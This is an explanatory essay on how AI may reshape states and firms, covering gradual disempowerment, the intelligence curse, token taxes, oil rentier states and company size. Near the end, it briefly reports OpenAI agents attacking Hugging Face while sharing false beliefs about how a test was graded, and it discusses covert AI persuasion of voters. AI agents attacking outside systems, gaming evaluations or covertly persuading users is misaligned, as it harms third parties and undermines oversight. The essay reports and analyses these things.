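A case in Washington partly supports their complaint about rushed decisions. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, used an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported that the tool valued some contracts at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. But politicians wanted quick cuts, and they would probably have made bad ones even without AI.

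Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey that for someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help at all. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell in April 2026, thinks this partly misses the point, since Hartzog and Silbey care about how institutions work and not just about what they produce. But he notes that trust in institutions and respect for their rules were falling long before AI, which he thinks is speeding up the decline.

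Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, and "death sentence" is much too strong for their evidence. The loss of expertise is still a serious worry, because it is hard to reverse. A ministry that has let its experienced staff go can't easily tell when its AI is wrong, and it has nobody to do the work if it switches the AI off.

### Lepore's artificial state

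The historian Jill Lepore believes that a new kind of state, which she calls the artificial state, is already replacing liberal democracy. In NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book*, an August 2026 interview, she says that private corporations own and control public debate, and that corporations and machines are taking over many functions of nation states. She describes this as "government by machine instead of government by consent".

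The evidence she mentions in the interview is mostly about social media and the erosion of democracy. It is relevant to her claim about public debate, but the record there is mixed. Beraja and colleagues cite research in which social media helped protest movements as well as populist parties. Her evidence doesn't show that companies have taken over the work of the state. Governments have hired private firms to collect taxes and fight wars for centuries, and what matters is whether they can replace those firms or take the work back.

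By that standard, Lepore's description fits some countries better than others. The American government could get Fable switched off, but Ukraine could not make SpaceX extend its satellite coverage.

### Whether slow adoption protects institutions

All these writers expect AI to change government greatly. Kapoor and colleagues also think AI will be transformative, but they expect the change to come only as fast as organisations can adapt. Even if AI designs a drug in an afternoon, clinical trials still take years. Two of them had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. One reason for caution is that a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases.

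A tax department's experience supports them. Bullock and colleagues describe a field test in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. But the department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear procedure for following them up, a problem that a more accurate model would not have solved.

But some government organisations adopt AI faster than others. Chinese police were buying more facial recognition technology within three months of local unrest, and it seems to have helped suppress unrest. Security agencies have money, urgent reasons to act and fewer people they must consult, while a welfare office may spend years on a new computer system. If that pattern holds, a state could become both despotic and absent, identifying protesters quickly while failing to answer citizens' letters. This possibility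 is easy to miss if despotism and absence are pictured as walls on opposite sides of a corridor.

Slow adoption protects people when the government uses AI against them. If Australia had tested Robodebt on a few thousand people and waited for complaints, it might have spared hundreds of thousands of others. But slow adoption doesn't protect against a flood of AI-enabled fraud from outside government, because fraudsters can act before a ministry finishes procuring its own systems.

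Kapoor and colleagues want to keep institutions as a source of stability while seriously reforming them, and they reject both rushing ahead and defending the status quo. They accept that slowing down can buy valuable time but object when preserving existing arrangements becomes the goal, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. This is sensible, but they don't settle whether institutions can reform quickly enough, and their own argument that organisations change slowly is a reason to doubt it.

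An agency can adopt AI quickly for tasks where delay is the main harm and more slowly for those where mistakes are. A tax office could use AI straight away to sort incoming objections and grant the obvious ones, while still requiring an experienced official to approve every penalty. But it would have to keep paying officials for work that software could do more cheaply, and a government short of money would be tempted to lay them off.

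## What ties a state to its people if it no longer needs their work?

A tax office that replaces its clerks with software saves their salaries. It also loses staff who might have refused an improper order, and the state loses the income tax they paid. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that enough losses of this kind would weaken people's influence over the state even if elections continued as before.

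Kulveit and colleagues think states serve their people fairly well for two reasons. Citizens have formal control through voting and public consultations, and the state depends on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence is easy to overlook because no state has ever existed without it, but they suspect it has done more than formal control to make states serve their people.

Part of the support for this view comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects to get money and men for war. Governments also paid for mass education because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. On this account, autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan invested in schooling and the rule of law because they had to, and two generations later both countries were democracies.

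A state can need people's work and still treat them terribly. The Soviet Union needed the miners in its labour camps, and planters in the American South depended on the people they enslaved. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work, which requires some freedom. So the argument that people lose protection when the state no longer needs their work fits best in countries where they can already strike, emigrate or refuse to pay taxes.

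### Taxes, soldiers and courts

A government funded by taxes on wages gains when people earn more, which gives it a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, because tax revenue would come from AI profits instead. Governments also rely on most people paying their taxes without being forced, and they would need that goodwill less.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, security forces restrain a government in two ways. The government has to avoid turning its own soldiers and police against it, or doing too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers would not fire on the crowds protecting officers who had rebelled against President Ferdinand Marcos, and he fled the country within days. But refusing doesn't always stop a government. In May 1989, General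 Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government used other commanders and court-martialled him. With automated forces, it wouldn't have needed to find commanders who would obey.

People have also been able to revolt as a last resort. A government that could predict unrest and break it up early would have less to fear from them, and the Chinese police's use of facial recognition is a modest step toward that.

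Courts matter because people interpret the law, and sometimes bend it. In the eighteenth century, English law prescribed death for stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house, and juries regularly valued stolen goods at 39 shillings to spare defendants the death penalty. An AI judge might apply the law as written. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that if AI drafts and interprets legislation, the law could become too complicated for people to follow without AI's help.

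The case about courts and the law is the weakest of the three. A state needs only a few thousand judges, so ordinary people never gained much leverage over it by staffing the courts. Most people already can't follow a tax code without an accountant, and cheap AI advice could make the law easier for them to use. But they might lose the mercy that a jury can show.

A state that no longer needs its people's work could still look well governed. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a country with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, where people still vote. But the government could take away civil liberties more easily, because it would depend less on the people who objected. Politicians might also lose control if they relied on AI to tell them what to legislate.

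### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people make money for them and affect whether they stay in power. If AI replaces their labour, the first reason disappears. Drago and Laine call the result the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with valuable minerals to end up poorer and worse governed than others.

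Drago and Laine argue that teaching jobs are at risk even if parents always prefer human teachers, because a state that no longer earns anything from educated workers has little reason to fund schools. This overstates the risk in a democracy, where parents vote and want schools for their children's sake. The argument is more plausible for a dictatorship.

The two arguments differ over who does the harm. In Drago and Laine's version, identifiable people, such as rulers and the owners of AI companies, neglect everyone else because they benefit from doing so. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require anyone to benefit in the end. Each ministry or company adopts AI for sensible reasons, competitors force the reluctant to follow, and people in general lose influence.

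Drago and Laine also differ from Kulveit and colleagues over what to do. Drago and Laine want technology that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, so that investing in people stays profitable. They also want stronger democratic institutions, but don't trust institutions alone to resist the new incentives. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have and limiting how much AI acquires, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

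Drago and Laine propose technology that helps people work, but they also predict that companies will eventually find that keeping people involved slows the AI down and makes its work worse. If they are right, this technology would only postpone the problem, unless governments kept paying for it after it had stopped being the cheapest option.

### A budget that needs fewer workers

A state could stay rich while depending less on workers. Suppose, for example, that a country's income is 100. Workers earn 60 and pay 30% of it in tax. The owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings and company shares, earn 40 and pay 15%. Then AI takes over many jobs, and workers' earnings fall to 20 while owners' earnings rise to 80.

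| | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Labour's part of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30% of 60 = 18 | 15% of 40 = 6 | 24 | three quarters |
| After AI, same tax rates | 30% of 20 = 6 | 15% of 80 = 12 | 18 | one third |
| After AI, higher capital tax | 30% of 20 = 6 | 22.5% of 80 = 18 | 24 | one quarter |

With the higher capital tax, the government has as much to spend as before. But if every worker refused to pay tax, it would now lose 6 instead of 18, which it could survive.

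Economic growth could make the state richer still. If AI also doubled the country's income to 200, and labour still earned a fifth of it, the original tax rates would bring in 36. That is 50% more than the government originally collected, even though wages would have fallen from 60 to 40.

Protecting people's incomes would cost far more than protecting the state's. Workers kept 42 after tax before AI but keep only 14 afterwards, with total income still at 100. Replacing the missing 28 would take more than the government's whole revenue. The government could cover this and still fund everything else by taxing capital at 57.5%. Owners would lose only their gains from AI and keep 34, as they did before.

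Workers would then get two thirds of their income from the state. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a danger in itself, because it solves the economic problem by making people rely on the state just when the state relies less on them. A government that can stop someone's income has more power over that person than one that only taxes it.

The example also assumes that capital stays put and keeps earning as much when the tax rises. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites a study of a 15% tax on capital income in the United Kingdom, in which International Monetary Fund researchers estimated that households would lose more than twice as much income as the tax raised. A state that got three quarters of its revenue from capital would also have to worry about what the owners wanted, because it would depend on them instead of on workers, a much larger group.

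Taxing the remaining workers harder wouldn't solve the problem. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula for the largest share of national income that a government can raise from labour taxes:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people's taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of national income when labour earns 60 out of 100, but only about 18% when it earns 20, which is less than the 24 the government in the example needs. The formula comes from *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), which shows that the maximum approaches zero as capital's share approaches one.

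### How much states rely on workers now

The first row of the table is close to the American federal budget. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that labour provides about three quarters of federal tax revenue. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of all federal tax revenue and individual income taxes about 49%, with roughly four fifths of the income tax coming from wages and retirement income. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in the United Kingdom in 2024.

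Companies contribute much less. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), which covers 38 mostly rich countries, corporate income tax brought in 11.9% of the average member's tax revenue in 2023. Drago and Laine suggest using this kind of figure as a warning sign. In their view, the intelligence curse is taking hold if rich countries' revenues start to look like Saudi Arabia's, where oil supplies about 75%.

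Recent tax data suggest that many governments are becoming more dependent on workers. An OECD (2025) report found that labour taxes had pushed revenues to a record high in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, social security contributions rose as a share of national income in 26 of the 36 countries with data. Populations are also ageing, and the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) lists both the shrinking working-age population and labour-replacing technology as threats to the main source of funding for pensions and benefits. For a while, a shortage of workers could make each one more valuable to the treasury, but it would also give governments a strong reason to automate.

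AI companies, meanwhile, pay little tax. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Five profitable technology giants, including Microsoft and Nvidia, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali warns that the economy could grow while the tax base that pays for public services shrinks.

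### The proposal to tax tokens

One answer is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. AI companies already bill many customers by the token, so the tax could work like a sales tax. In Irwin and colleagues' version, a 10% tax on tokens sold for $1 would add 10 cents, which the seller would pass to the government of the country where the customer is. A country with no AI companies of its own could therefore collect the tax.

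The most obvious way to evade the tax is to report too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the reported count against their own logs. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for each type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil tax. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. The first two checks don't work reliably yet, and none of the three covers a company that runs a freely available model on its own machines.

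The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a similar proposal in Congress, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, on 7 August 2026. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) explains that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less, and would rise if unemployment went higher. At the base rates, a company with $10 billion of token sales and $12 billion of AI revenue would owe $360 million, which is 3% of its AI revenue. The money would create public jobs in areas such as house building and child care. Records of the U.S. Congress show that the bill went to two House committees, a stage that most bills never get past.

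Korinek and Lockwood would apply a token tax only to final consumers, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage useful investment. Irwin and colleagues agree. Under this approach, a bank that replaced its call centre with AI would pay no token tax. Casar's bill, by contrast, is partly meant to save jobs by making such replacements more expensive. It would even tax a company that used a freely available model to cut its wage costs.

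A token tax could close the budget gap, but it wouldn't make the state need its people again. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to care about citizens. But a government funded by token taxes would depend on AI for its revenue, which is the situation Irwin and colleagues fear. Taxing consumption keeps a link to ordinary people because the revenue comes from their spending, but that link is weak if the state has just given them the money they spend.

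Even taxes on consumption could fail in the long run. Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which AI systems reinvest most of what they produce and people consume little of it. The government would then have to tax the AI's growing capital directly, much like deciding how much of a forest to cut each year. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually about 4%.

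### What happened in states that live on oil

Both arguments use the example of rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tax their people's work very little. If these states neglect and repress their people, states that get most of their income from AI might too.

The evidence is more mixed than the analogy suggests. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine more carefully quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been ruled by autocrats since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea,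 infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan had come to power during one. This supports the idea that practical dependence matters, but these rulers depended on people staying peaceful, not on their work. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

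Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the best-known study of the subject, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and for whether a country was in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces the demand for democracy. They can also pay for stronger security forces. Finally, oil brings wealth without moving people into the factory and office jobs where they learn to organise.

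In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the idea that oil wealth makes countries less democratic. They pointed out that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia wasn't a democracy before it found oil, so the fact that it isn't one now is weak evidence that oil is the cause. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. Generally, the countries did not, and in some of the tests resources seemed to help democracy.

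Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long time span hid a turning point. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil did make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies after this change.

Oil may do its political damage through the income that reaches the government. Most income from AI currently goes to private companies, so the state would become a rentier only by taxing them heavily or taking them over. A large tax on AI meant to protect democracy could therefore weaken it, though leaving the money with the companies has its own dangers.

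Norway is the most hopeful case. It found large amounts of oil in 1969, taxed the profits heavily and put much of the money into a national fund, which Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a watchful press, and it remained a thriving one. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that strong democracies generally escape the harm that oil does elsewhere. Venezuela is a reason not to rely too much on this. It had elected governments for forty years while living largely on oil, and then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

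Norway also never stopped needing its people. Only about 30% of its state revenue comes from oil, and most adults work and pay tax. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle a huge windfall, but it doesn't show whether a democracy could do without its workers. No oil state can show that, because even the richest still employ people, many of them foreigners, as soldiers, police and officials.

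### Whether votes are enough

If a democracy no longer depended on its people in practical ways, they would still have their votes. How much influence those votes would give them depends partly on how much they give them today. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in American policy. For each proposal, they compared the views of people on middle incomes, people near the top of the income range and powerful interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

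Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on policy after accounting for the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups. The views of the affluent had a large effect. A proposed change was adopted about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Newspapers reported the study as showing that the United States was an oligarchy.

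Critics replied that middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose views influence policy. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the same proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those, and the middle-income group on 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the original statistical model could miss influence by ordinary citizens, and noted that it explained very little of what government did.

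Counting wins this way treats a split of 51% against 49% as a full disagreement. Gilens's earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012), found that when the two groups' opinions were at least ten points apart, policy followed the affluent and bore almost no relation to what the middle wanted. So "oligarchy" was an exaggeration, but there is still reason to think that money counts for more when opinions are far apart.

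AI could divide the interests of affluent people from those of people on middle incomes. Today most affluent Americans work for a living, so they share many interests with people on middle incomes, including good schools and low taxes on wages. If the affluent lived on returns from AI and most other people lived on public payments, the two groups would disagree over those payments, which would be the largest item in the budget. Ordinary voters have often got what they wanted because richer people wanted it too, and they could lose that advantage.

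Better evidence that votes have power of their own comes from Brazil. Until the 1990s, Brazilians had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and many poorly educated voters spoiled theirs by mistake. Electronic voting machines that showed the candidate's photograph fixed this. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), Thomas Fujiwara found that as the machines spread, state governments spent more on health care, poorly educated mothers saw doctors more often during pregnancy, and fewer of them had underweight babies.

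Government treated the people in Fujiwara's study better once more of their votes counted, though nothing else had changed, including the value of their work to the state. This is a real problem for the view that democracies serve people mainly because they need their labour. But the government still depended on them as workers and taxpayers, so the result doesn't show that votes would be enough if that dependence ended.

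### AI that could change voters' minds

Voters have less control over a state or company that can easily change how they vote. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for citizens to organise. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also spend some of that money on persuading the public to accept it.

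The measurements they propose include tests of how well the leading models can play on people's emotions, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies. They also want closer monitoring of how models already in use influence their users. This monitoring would help most against covert persuasion, because people can't report persuasion they don't notice.

An assistant that millions of people use could decide a close election even if it weren't very persuasive. In 2016 Donald Trump won the presidency by winning Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than one percentage point. If one in a hundred of his voters in those states had switched to Hillary Clinton, she would have won all three. However, people probably change their minds about a single policy more easily than about which party to vote for.

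Open persuasion is easier to resist because voters can close the chat window and hear the other side, which will also have AI. The danger is greatest where one side can afford much more AI or controls the assistants that most people use. A government in that position could find it cheaper to persuade voters than to serve them.

### Acting while the state still needs people

The most practical response is for people to use both kinds of power now, while they still have them, to secure rights and income for later. Some workers have already done so. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers went on strike and demanded a complete ban on automated cranes and gates. They didn't get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. Both groups had leverage because ports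 and studios couldn't run without them, and that leverage will shrink as ports and studios come to need them less.

Politicians have started to offer voters something similar. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans a share in the companies. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) covers a bill from Senator Mark Kelly to spend money from technology companies on workers who lose their jobs. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of swing-state voters supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Campaign groups paid for much of this polling, so it may overstate support for the taxes, but they clearly have some.

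Timing is difficult because people have the most leverage before they lose their jobs, when the threat still seems distant. Casar's bill addresses this by having Congress agree now to a tax that would rise automatically if unemployment does, though a later Congress could repeal it.

Voters could also protect the check that soldiers and police provide, for instance by requiring a human officer to approve every use of force. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to push armies to automate, since a country that relied on human soldiers might lose a war. Police don't have to fight another country's police, so that pressure is much weaker for them and a rule covering them should be easier to keep.

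Korinek and Lockwood favour providing income by giving the public a stake in AI companies, through a national fund or shares that people own directly. The returns would be modest if AI disappointed and large if it transformed the economy. Korinek is an unpaid member of a council that advises Anthropic on economics, but the company had no say in the work.

Alaska has tried something close to this with oil. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put part of the oil money into a permanent fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from it. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, which makes it about as close to a rentier state as an American state can get, yet it still holds competitive elections. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could,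 because the legislature had to approve the payment annually. His successor won office promising to pay the dividend in full, but legislators have usually paid less. The constitution has kept governors from spending the money in the fund, but only an ordinary law provided for the dividend.

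## Do large companies keep their position when machine intelligence is cheap?

A public fund that gives citizens shares in today's large companies will protect those citizens only if the companies stay valuable. Large companies have long had an advantage because they can afford thousands of engineers, lawyers and analysts, and a rival needs years to hire a similar staff. If anyone can rent AI that does this work, the advantage could disappear. But a large company could use the same AI to do far more than it does now.

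### Why companies stop growing

The standard explanation of company size comes from the British economist Ronald Coase. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) asked why firms exist when people could simply buy each other's services. Coase answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each job, often before knowing exactly what the job will involve. An employee signs one contract and agrees to follow instructions within limits, so a manager can move that employee to another department without negotiating a new contract.

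Coase also asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. He thought that as a firm takes on more tasks, managing it gets harder and managers make more mistakes. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside.

Suppose a furniture maker has 20 tasks, from sanding to bookkeeping, that it could do itself or buy from others. The work costs the same either way, but buying a task adds $20,000 a year for finding a supplier, negotiating and checking the results. Managing the first task inside costs $2,000, the second $4,000, the third $6,000 and so on. The tenth costs $20,000, so the company does ten tasks itself and buys the other ten. AI then lowers both kinds of cost:

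| | Extra cost of buying a task | Cost of managing each further task inside | Tasks the company does itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20,000 | rises by $2,000 | 10 |
| AI helps managers more | $15,000 | rises by $1,000 | 15 |
| AI helps both equally | $10,000 | rises by $1,000 | 10 |
| AI helps buyers more | $5,000 | rises by $1,000 | 5 |

A company grows only if AI cuts the cost of managing work internally by a larger proportion than the cost of buying it from suppliers. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which made it easier both to run a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier. Size here means the number of tasks a company organises, so a company could grow while employing fewer people.

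*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) applies this reasoning to legal work. A company with its own lawyers pays a fixed amount each year plus a cost per job, while an outside law firm charges only per job. Suppose the fixed cost is $200,000, each contract costs $500 to handle inside, and a law firm charges $1,000. The company saves $500 on each contract, so it needs at least 400 contracts a year to cover the fixed cost. If AI halves both inside costs and the law firm doesn't change its price, 134 contracts are enough, and many smaller companies can do their own legal work. If the law firm also uses AI and cuts its price to $350, a company needs 1,000 contracts, and some large companies would do better to close their legal departments.

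Taxes can also make firms larger. Coase noted that a sales tax does this because it applies to what firms buy but not to what they do for themselves. A tax on AI tokens that did not cover companies running AI on their own machines would have the same effect, and would favour companies big enough to do so.

### The case for much larger companies

Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer, thinks AI will mostly reduce the cost of managing. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai points out that large companies can already spread fixed costs over more sales, but they stop growing because the people in them want different things. Managers compete for promotion, departments hide bad news, and owners have to pay for monitoring. If every worker were an AI with the chief executive's goals, nearly all of these costs would disappear. Looking only at efficiency, Dai sees no reason why copies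 of a single AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give two more reasons to expect companies to grow. First, AI workers generate data as they work, which a company can use to improve them, and it can copy each improvement to all of them at once. A company with more business would then have better workers, which would bring it more business. Second, AI could apply skills from one industry in another, so the economy might shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in almost every industry.

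Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build a model that shows what such a shift would require. They work at Google DeepMind, and they present their results as scenarios and not as forecasts. The model separates competence, meaning how well a worker does a task, from coordination, meaning how well workers combine their efforts. In their numerical example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers in a firm is

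1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score. Competence doesn't appear in the formula. Better engineers make a firm more productive at any size, but they don't change its best size. Coordination makes a huge difference. With a score of 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.95 it is 34, at 0.99 it is 174, and once the score passes 1 there is no limit, because each extra worker makes all the others more productive. A single giant AI firm can then supply any market that is big enough, though human firms may survive in small ones.

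People seem unlikely to reach that threshold, since they have limited attention, know things they can't put into words and pursue their own careers. Copies of one AI can pass on everything they are working on and share a single aim.

AI agents have so far worked together badly. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when handing over work or pursued different aims. Newer models may do better, but OpenAI's Noam Brown said in September 2026 that coordination among agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. Brown credited the rest to single agents that can work for a long time.

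Copies can also share mistakes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they improvised, many of which relied on the same false beliefs about how the test was graded. A company staffed by copies might have no office politics, but its staff could all miss the same mistake in a plan.

Dai's argument is also weaker support for large corporations keeping their position than it first seems. Dai expects that some countries may nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AI to outcompete countries that don't. Efficiency would then favour enormous organisations, but the most successful one would be a state rather than a corporation.

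### The case for smaller companies and newcomers

AI could instead mostly reduce the cost of buying. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider AI agents that search, negotiate and make contracts for people and companies. This work accounts for most of the costs that Coase described. An agent can collect hundreds of quotes at once, and its time costs so little that it can start negotiating a summer rental 18 months ahead. A small manufacturer using one could buy as carefully as a company with a purchasing department.

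Such agents would also threaten profits that depend on inattentive customers. Many people pay for a phone contract that doesn't suit them because comparing the alternatives is tedious. An agent could make the comparison for them, and advertising may have less effect on it.

But large companies may supply the agents. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, distinguish an agent that customers bring with them from one that an online marketplace provides. The marketplace's agent may work better there because it has access to more data, but it can also steer customers towards whatever makes the marketplace most money. The internet is also a reason for caution, because many economists expected easy price comparison to eliminate differences in price between sellers, and it largely failed to.

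AI prices are also falling fast enough to help newcomers. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls 13-fold a year on average. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, but less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. At that average rate, AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years.

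Other estimates of how fast the price is falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of about threefold a year on a mathematics competition, and another of up to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. Test questions are easier to price than finished work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts and for a person to check the result, and those costs probably fall more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, noted that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall may come from a subsidy that could end.

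Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for an AI company to cut off its customers or raise prices sharply. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier. A small company can therefore run, on its own hardware, a model about as capable as the leading labs' best from a year earlier. This is enough for bookkeeping, but much less useful in a business where competitors use the latest models.

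Whether AI favours large firms may depend on the industry. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that it favours large, integrated firms where knowledge goes out of date slowly. Where knowledge changes quickly, large firms struggle to keep rewriting their systems, and a buyer can replace a poor outside supplier faster than a manager can fix a poor department. By this reasoning, a cement company might grow while an advertising agency breaks up.

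### New companies in China

The best evidence on new firms comes from China. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) used records of more than 12 million companies registered between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres. They compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

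The cells with AI expertise each gained about five more new companies per quarter than the others. That adds up to about 51,000 companies a quarter, or 6% of all new companies in China. Small companies, with registered capital below one million yuan (about $140,000), accounted for the whole increase, while the number of new large companies fell. Founding teams also became smaller, and a smaller share of founders had recently started another company. When Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison using patents unrelated to AI, the effect largely vanished, which suggests that the increase wasn't just a result of those areas being more inventive in general.

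The link to AI is convincing, but the link to ChatGPT is less direct because OpenAI doesn't officially offer it in China. Founders must have used Chinese models, found a way round the restrictions or responded to the general excitement. A law that took effect in July 2024 also encouraged founders to register less capital, because they now have to contribute it within five years. Comparing cells in the same city removes much of the law's effect, but only if founders in both kinds of cell reacted to it in the same way.

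A registration also doesn't show whether the company survived or took customers from anyone. Cai and colleagues suggest that AI may reduce market concentration, but thousands of tiny companies can open without taking sales from a large one. They cite research by Babina and colleagues, from before ChatGPT, in which American firms that invested in AI grew faster in sales, staff and market value.

Counts of new businesses are even harder to interpret. US applications to start a business rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to more than 5 million in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

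Imas and colleagues read the current evidence as showing leaner start-ups and flatter management, but no large change yet in employment or market structure. This fits the test results in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models, including the two that lead its overall ranking, real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Companies that make AI

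A new company that only uses AI, such as a consultancy, can rent a model for a few dollars, but a new frontier lab has to build its own. Very few newcomers could raise as much as Anthropic spends on computing, which Epoch AI estimates at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

Even so, the leader's share has fallen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measured the market for AI model services with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months.

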